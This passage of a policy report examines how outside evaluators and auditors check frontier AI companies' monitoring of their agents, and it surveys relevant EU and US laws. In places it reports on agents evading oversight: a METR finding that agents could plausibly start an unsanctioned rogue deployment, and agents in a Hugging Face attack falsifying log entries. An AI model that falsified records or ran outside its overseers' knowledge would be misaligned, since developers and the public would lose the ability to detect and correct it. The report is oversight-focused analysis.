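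The retention terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not mention hash chains, write-once storage or two-person approval for deleting transcripts. The companies might still use some of these measures, since they have little reason to describe their security in a document for customers. An outside auditor could confirm whether they do without publishing details that would help an attacker.

The closest public example of reconciling two sets of records is a test in which investigators from METR and Redwood Research traced messages back to transcripts at OpenAI. The test worked well, but it covered only one incident. It was possible only because the agents had left a second record on their message board. An AI company could make a similar check every month by comparing its list of runs with its transcripts. Publishing the two totals and the number of unexplained gaps would reveal little beyond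 the size of its operations.

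## What can outside evaluators check, and who sets their limits?

Outsiders can compare an AI company's list of runs with its transcripts only if the company gives them access. OpenAI has written that outside assessors strengthen its own testing and protect against "self-confirmation". In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access meant to be close to an employee's.

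The access outside evaluators need depends on what they want to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine whether a developer did its own assessment properly, from assessments that apply independent methods. A reviewer can often check a developer's reasoning from documents alone, but independent methods usually require access to the model, the stored records or both. Talking to staff helps with both kinds of assessment, because staff know things that nobody wrote down.

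### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

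The evidence about the models was probably stronger than the evidence about the monitoring. METR could test the models itself, so it did not have to accept a company's description of what they could do. It relied mostly on public documents and what the companies told it to assess the monitoring, except at Anthropic, where a METR staff member had tested the monitoring directly.

The companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But it disclosed redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some interesting supporting details without saying so.

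Companies could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. If one had left, readers might never have learned that it had taken part. A company with embarrassing results has the most reason to leave, so a report under these terms could make the industry look safer than it is.

METR admits that it designed the process partly to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, as most careful writers would. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, although regulators and customers would find them very useful.

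As in the Hugging Face investigation, METR took no payment but depended on the companies for future access. It tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Closer access at OpenAI and Anthropic

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

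OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had. This was less transparent than the arrangement for the Frontier Risk Report. The evaluators said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

METR's next large assessment was at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of their progress, and interviews with researchers. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration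 to AI. Outsiders could not have made this estimate from public data, because some of the models were unreleased. But the scores came from Anthropic's own version of a public index, so the estimate depends on how carefully Anthropic measured them.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

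Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a better argument than commercial secrecy alone, although a company protecting its lead would also want the redactions.

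METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Research speed at Anthropic |
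|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment period | 16 February to 16 March | 21 July to 11 August | 11 weeks, into October |
| Main evidence | Internal models with raw reasoning, and information from four companies | Internal code and documents, some technical staff | Data on unreleased models, interviews with researchers |
| Could the company redact? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could METR disclose redactions? | Yes, and it did so if they were highly relevant | No | Yes |

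### Why a notice of redactions helps

If an outside report mentions no serious fault, the evaluators may have found none, or the company may have removed it. Suppose that evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious fault in 20 of them, and that companies redact 15 of these faults. From the other 80 reports, companies redact eight pieces of important but harmless evidence, such as details of a training method. (The numbers are invented.)

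If the evaluators can't mention redactions, readers see 95 reports that describe no serious fault. Fifteen of these hide one, but readers can't tell which. If the evaluators always disclose important redactions, 72 of the 95 reports will have no notice, and none of those will hide a fault that the evaluators found. The other 23 will have a notice, and 15 of them, about two-thirds, will hide a serious fault. A board member or regulator would then know which companies to question, without any secret becoming public.

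A notice also gives companies less reason to remove bad news, because readers will see that something important is missing. But it can make readers equally suspicious of a company protecting a genuine trade secret. A table like METR's reduces this problem by showing what kind of evidence is missing, so readers can judge whether the company's reason is plausible.

But readers still have to trust the evaluators' interpretation of the evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

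A redaction notice also covers only evidence that the evaluators saw. If a company refuses to hand over a set of transcripts, there is nothing to redact. To learn of such refusals, readers would need a list of what the evaluators asked for and what the company refused. The evaluators would also need to know enough about the company's systems to ask for the right things.

### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

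Anthropic said in September 2026 that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Reuters, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings.

Accenture was already a close business partner of Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture also sells a cybersecurity platform that it launched with Anthropic. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt sales at Accenture, Faculty's parent company.

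Anthropic bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, but only from the required outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The reason for the rule applies equally to embedded evaluators, even though they do a different job. Anthropic could explain whether it considers the Accenture partnership a financial interest and, if so, how it will separate Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude.

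The partnership does not show that Faculty will be lenient. A large consultancy may even cope with losing access to one AI company more easily than a small non-profit would if its main work depended on that access. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. To earn that trust, Faculty would need to publish its terms, including its fee and any limits on what it can report.

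In September, evaluators also issued minimum conditions for their work in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The conditions are independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. These would help evaluators who want to publish bad news, but would do less to correct the judgement of those with a commercial reason to overlook it, so evaluators should also disclose their business ties.

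### Who decides what evaluators publish?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

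Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block the firm's first reports, which the public will probably use to judge whether the arrangement works.

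OpenAI told Reuters it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The METR and Redwood researchers who tested its monitoring in the summer were not allowed to disclose this. OpenAI may have changed its practice since then, or treated the summer pilot as an exception.

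Some disagreement is hard to avoid because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, if a new training method makes a model much more capable but also teaches it to hide its reasoning, evaluators can hardly explain the danger without describing the method. They could still publish their conclusion, disclose that OpenAI or Anthropic had removed the explanation, and give the full version to someone who can act on it.

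The companies also worried that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work. This might discourage theft, but employees may speak less openly with a colleague in the room. The companies also discussed preventing an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That rule is reasonable if it applies to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not carry out another assessment like the Frontier Risk Report with staff embedded at all four companies.

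### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The three dispute this, and two link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

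Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

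Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

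OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October that the firings were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes them as saying that an internal investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. They said OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, and they did not specify what the researchers had shared or with whom. They also agreed with the letter about keeping advanced models monitorable and said they remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

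The two accounts may partly describe the same conduct. OpenAI might regard a message to METR as mishandling sensitive information, while the sender regarded it as a normal part of the job. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy in force at the time, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Neither side has published this evidence. The board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies that received the researchers' letter, could ask someone independent to examine the evidence confidentially.

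The dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI denies that it punishes people for raising concerns, but an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help, especially if the evaluators also had a copy.

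### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. The table gives the main terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

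| Assessor | Main question | Evidence it may examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone detect it? | Selected models, training data, reasoning and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run |
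| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment evaluations? | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many older transcripts | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's agreement gives it unusual freedom to choose its evidence, though only within one run. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR would set its own priorities and decide what to search for. If METR can draw its own random sample from all the run's transcripts, including those no monitor flagged, it could estimate how much misbehaviour the monitors missed. Outsiders can also see why OpenAI picked this run, since it is the largest. But METR can't use this run to find out how often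 models misbehave in smaller runs or in everyday internal use.

In October, METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring, but they have not settled its scope. That assessment could show more than the others about whether OpenAI's monitoring team is reliable.

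A six-person Apollo Research team is working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The agreement limits access to specific models, claims and periods.

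Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI decides who is interviewed. A company can miss important witnesses this way even if it has nothing to hide. Suppose three of 200 employees know that a log was switched off for a week, and the company, unaware of this, approves 20 people for interviews. The chance that the 20 include any of the three is about 27%.

If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about retaliation would probably not go ahead with the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list.

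Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from errors and rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In the missing log example, Apollo could publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation if the stored records showed the same gap. Apollo's access to records therefore determines how much of what employees say it can use.

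Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the clearest terms of the four. Transluce's staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

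Transluce will publish what further access it requested, whether OpenAI agreed, and how this affected its conclusions. It can raise disputes directly with the board's Safety and Security Committee. It will also give the committee its complete findings, so people with authority over OpenAI will see any that the company removes from the public version.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, and under these terms Transluce couldn't publish a test result about a model like it. Some results could reveal how capable an unreleased model is, but the ban also covers results that wouldn't. Transluce can at least disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

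Goodfire's work seems less like an independent check. The company will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's tools may well make OpenAI's models safer, but staff who later assessed a training run they had helped to debug would be reviewing their own work.

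### Employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI now describes the access as deep, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive some of the internal resources its researchers use. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

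Evaluators with access to Slack can search old messages for problems that nobody thought to mention. Slack also contains a great deal of private and commercial information, most of which has no bearing on safety. OpenAI could let evaluators search the channels where staff discuss monitoring, training and incidents without opening all the others.

METR's October proposal gives a more useful standard than Altman's phrase. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". An employee who studies monitoring needs to search logs, read the monitor's code and ask its designers how it works, but does not need unrelated material such as payroll records. METR's access may come close to this standard for one training run, while the other assessors' access probably falls well short.

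Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on so much of what assessors examine. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

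OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That is a fair reason to start with short pilots, and OpenAI invited these capable critics voluntarily. Because source code and unreleased models would be valuable to thieves and rivals, security concerns justify some limits, mainly on what evaluators can take away. Such limits include the company devices and escorts used in the summer pilot and the cooling-off periods in OpenAI's new protocols. Security is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which transcripts or employees evaluators see once those controls are in place.

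None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. A second Transluce assessment, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, would come closest. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to include information on how evaluation results influence decisions to release a model, but they have not finalised the details.

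## What do laws and public commitments require?

OpenAI and Anthropic negotiate with outside evaluators over what the evaluators can see. A law could instead give auditors a right to a company's records. No American law yet does this for developers of the most capable models, but Illinois has passed one that will from 2028. In the EU, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models since August 2026. None of these rules requires a company to separate the team that keeps its transcripts from the team that evaluates its models.

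### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that year, while Meta declined and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

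The code's safety and security chapter comes closer to a rule on separation of duties than any of the American texts. A company can comply with the chapter through an arrangement very close to the Three Lines Model. It makes a board committee responsible for overseeing risk, and executives such as the head of research responsible for managing it. Another executive, who does not also run research or product development, supports and monitors this work. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, tells the board whether the whole process is adequate.

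But "monitoring" in this part of the code means checking how the company manages risk, not reading transcripts. The executive who oversees it may also oversee the risk assessments. A company could therefore follow the code while one department records the work of the company's agents, runs the monitor and evaluates the models, as long as its head does not also run research. Internal auditors would be the main check on that department, and the code gives the company a lot of freedom to decide how much they do.

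The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models. A company can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it started looking early and found no one qualified. Evaluators should receive adequate access, information and time, but the code does not define "adequate" precisely enough to settle a dispute over access to a particular set of transcripts. A company should not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of evaluators' tests without their permission.

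The code partly prevents companies from choosing which transcripts to show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In its report on a model, a company includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provides more if the AI Office asks. Five transcripts are too few to measure a rare behaviour, but the company can't pick the five that look best. The rule covers only evaluations, so it does not help anyone study ordinary use.

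Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the one under review. An organisation that accepts free use of models from several developers might not qualify.

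The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to supplying incomplete or misleading information as to breaking the main duties.

The AI Act mostly concerns models that a company has put on the European market. It is less clear how far the Act applies to models that only the company's staff use, such as the internal research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

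### Logging duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act separately requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically. Companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

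Even then, they will do little to preserve the records of AI developers' own agents. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, and a coding agent at an AI company usually falls outside the listed categories, however capable it is.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with laws in California, New York and the EU, which mostly rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

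From 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has done so. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. This could include checking who can delete transcripts, although the law does not mention transcripts.

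Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. The law does not define "financial interest". Owning shares would surely count, and a business partnership might too, such as the one between Anthropic and Accenture, which owns Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. The company also chooses its auditor, and the law does not stop it from switching to a more agreeable one the next year.

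The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes under the law. The company may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may forbid copying. The law does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary if the company and the auditor disagree.

The company must keep the full audit report for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards. It must also keep anything it redacts from a published document for five years. But it has no duty to keep the transcripts, so it could legally delete unflagged ones long before the annual audit.

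The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify any redactions as far as secrecy allows. The report must also describe what kind of information the auditor reviewed. State officials can ask for the report, but the law entitles them only to a redacted copy. Another provision exempts unredacted copies held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

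The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law lists failing to have the required audit as a violation, but it does not list refusing to give the auditor access. The state's attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access does not count as the required audit, and a court would have to decide.

### Reporting incidents and protecting staff

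Illinois also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. Under a rule like this, a company with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report.

Many incidents would not count under the Illinois definition. It covers deaths, injuries, very large losses, and cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it is exempt. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some log entries during a test of hacking rather than deception, so the exemption might not have applied. But it is debatable whether their actions increased catastrophic risk enough to qualify.

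The Illinois law protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not list outside auditors or evaluators. An employee who told an auditor about missing transcripts might therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general, even though the auditor would probably know better what to do with the information. Illinois could fix this by adding auditors to the list.

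### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Developers must describe their approach to using outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but they write that policy themselves. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York, like Illinois, expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations, according to Wilson Sonsini.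 California allows employees to sue over retaliation.

California passed two more laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, sets up a scheme, voluntary for developers, in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems and models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California State Senate, and will require these organisations to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess.

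AB 1405 regulates AI auditors rather than developers. The state must set up a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Registered auditors must not have any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence or objectivity. This standard is broader than the Illinois rule and closer to the accountants' idea of independence in appearance. A business partnership between an auditor's owner and an AI company would be much harder to defend under AB 1405 than under the Illinois rule.

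The rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes an earlier version that would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version forbids auditors to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor can therefore apply to the company as soon as their work on the audit ends, unless the general rule on relationships prevents it.

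If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not require any company to hire an auditor.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but would go further by giving the auditor access to records, staff and systems as well as documents. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that six sponsors, three from each party, introduced the bill on 23 July and that the House referred it to committee the same day, with no further action listed as of September. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

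The largest developers, defined as those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI over three years, would also need a federally licensed verification organisation. The annual audit would check whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework, the company's risk monitoring and its safeguards are good enough.

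Under the bill, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry to get a licence. An official in the Commerce Department would set the detailed rules on funding and conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on how independent the verifiers are. Few organisations have both the necessary expertise and no links to the industry, so a very strict rule could leave too few verifiers to do the work.

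Verifiers would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it before the government saw it. The government could read the unredacted version and review any redaction in the public version that officials thought went too far.

The company and the verifier would have to keep the report and its supporting materials for at least five years. These provisions, like those in Illinois, would not stop a company from deleting a transcript before the verifier asked for it.

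A company that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. A verifier would also have reason to insist on access, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified was inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended a suitable remedy that the company failed to carry out.

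The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but losing the licence would then be the main punishment for careless work.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

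The accord includes several arrangements that supporters of internal audit want, but its value depends on what the companies do next. They could publish their auditors' names, terms of access and reporting lines to let outsiders check whether the auditors are independent, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to make them.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside check of developers | Test of independence | Maximum penalty |
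|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act enforceable since August, code voluntary | Outside model evaluations under the code, with exceptions | The Commission's experts must be independent of all AI providers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Annual audit | No financial interest, and no fee that depends on the results | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
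| California SB 53 | In force | None required | None | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary | Verifiers must be independent of the companies they assess | None for staying out |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted, registration required from 2029 | None required | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence or objectivity | Removal of the auditor from the register, and referral |
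| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect 1 January 2027 | None required | None | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee when last recorded in September | Annual audit, and six-monthly reports on the largest developers | Auditors: no financial interest. Verifiers: independent of the AI industry | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | External auditor | Auditor must be external | None |

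### An auditor who receives only flagged transcripts

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a large AI company hires an auditor to find out whether its monitoring works. The auditor has no ties to the company or to any other AI developer, and receives a fixed fee. The company stores a million transcripts but gives the auditor only the 5,000 that its monitor flagged. The auditor can check how well staff handled these, but can't tell how much the monitor missed.

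This auditor passes every independence test in the table because the tests all concern the auditor's relationships and money. Only a rule on access, or on disclosing limits on that access, could help.

The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would most clearly prevent the problem. It would require a verifier to judge whether the company's risk monitoring is adequate, and the company to provide whatever is reasonably necessary for that. The verifier could hardly make this judgement without unflagged transcripts. However, the company would have to provide them only "upon request", and a verifier who didn't realise that the other 995,000 transcripts existed might never ask. A verifier who asked and was refused would have to describe any material limitation in the report.

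In Illinois, an auditor's access to transcripts the monitor did not flag depends on what "reasonably necessary" means. The auditor could argue that the law requires the company's framework to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and that evidence of this would mostly be in unflagged transcripts. The company could reply that the audit only checks whether it follows its framework. If the company promised only to run a monitor, it could prove that it does so without showing anyone an unflagged transcript. A more detailed promise would strengthen the auditor's claim to the transcripts, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

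If the Illinois auditor did not get the other transcripts, the report would still have to describe the nature of the information reviewed. The auditor might satisfy the law by writing "We read 5,000 transcripts", but a careful reader would see that the sample was selective only if the report added that the company's monitor had flagged those transcripts.

The EU's rules would not clearly prevent the company from giving a private auditor only flagged transcripts. The code requires adequate access for outside evaluators who test models, but it is unclear whether this would cover an audit of stored records. But if the Commission demanded a random sample of all the transcripts to check compliance, and the company sent only flagged ones, the company could face a fine for supplying incomplete information.

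SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not prevent a company from showing an auditor only a narrow sample of transcripts that the company chose, since neither gives an auditor access to anything. SB 813's requirement of credible methods might lead a verifier to refuse such a sample, but the company could then leave the voluntary scheme. Under AB 1405, an auditor's duties of objectivity and integrity might include telling readers how the company chose the transcripts, though the wording does not settle this, and the duties would bind the auditor rather than the company. The White House accord creates no legal duty to hand over the remaining transcripts.

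The company would take a bigger legal risk if it advertised the result. California and Illinois both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A claim that an independent auditor had found the monitoring effective could break this rule if the company did not disclose that the auditor had seen only flagged transcripts. Both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

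If the company had already deleted the unflagged transcripts under an ordinary retention policy, a right of access would come too late under any of these rules. A developer could solve both problems by promising in its published framework to keep a random sample of all transcripts and to let auditors draw from it themselves. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that broke the promise could be penalised. The company could later withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
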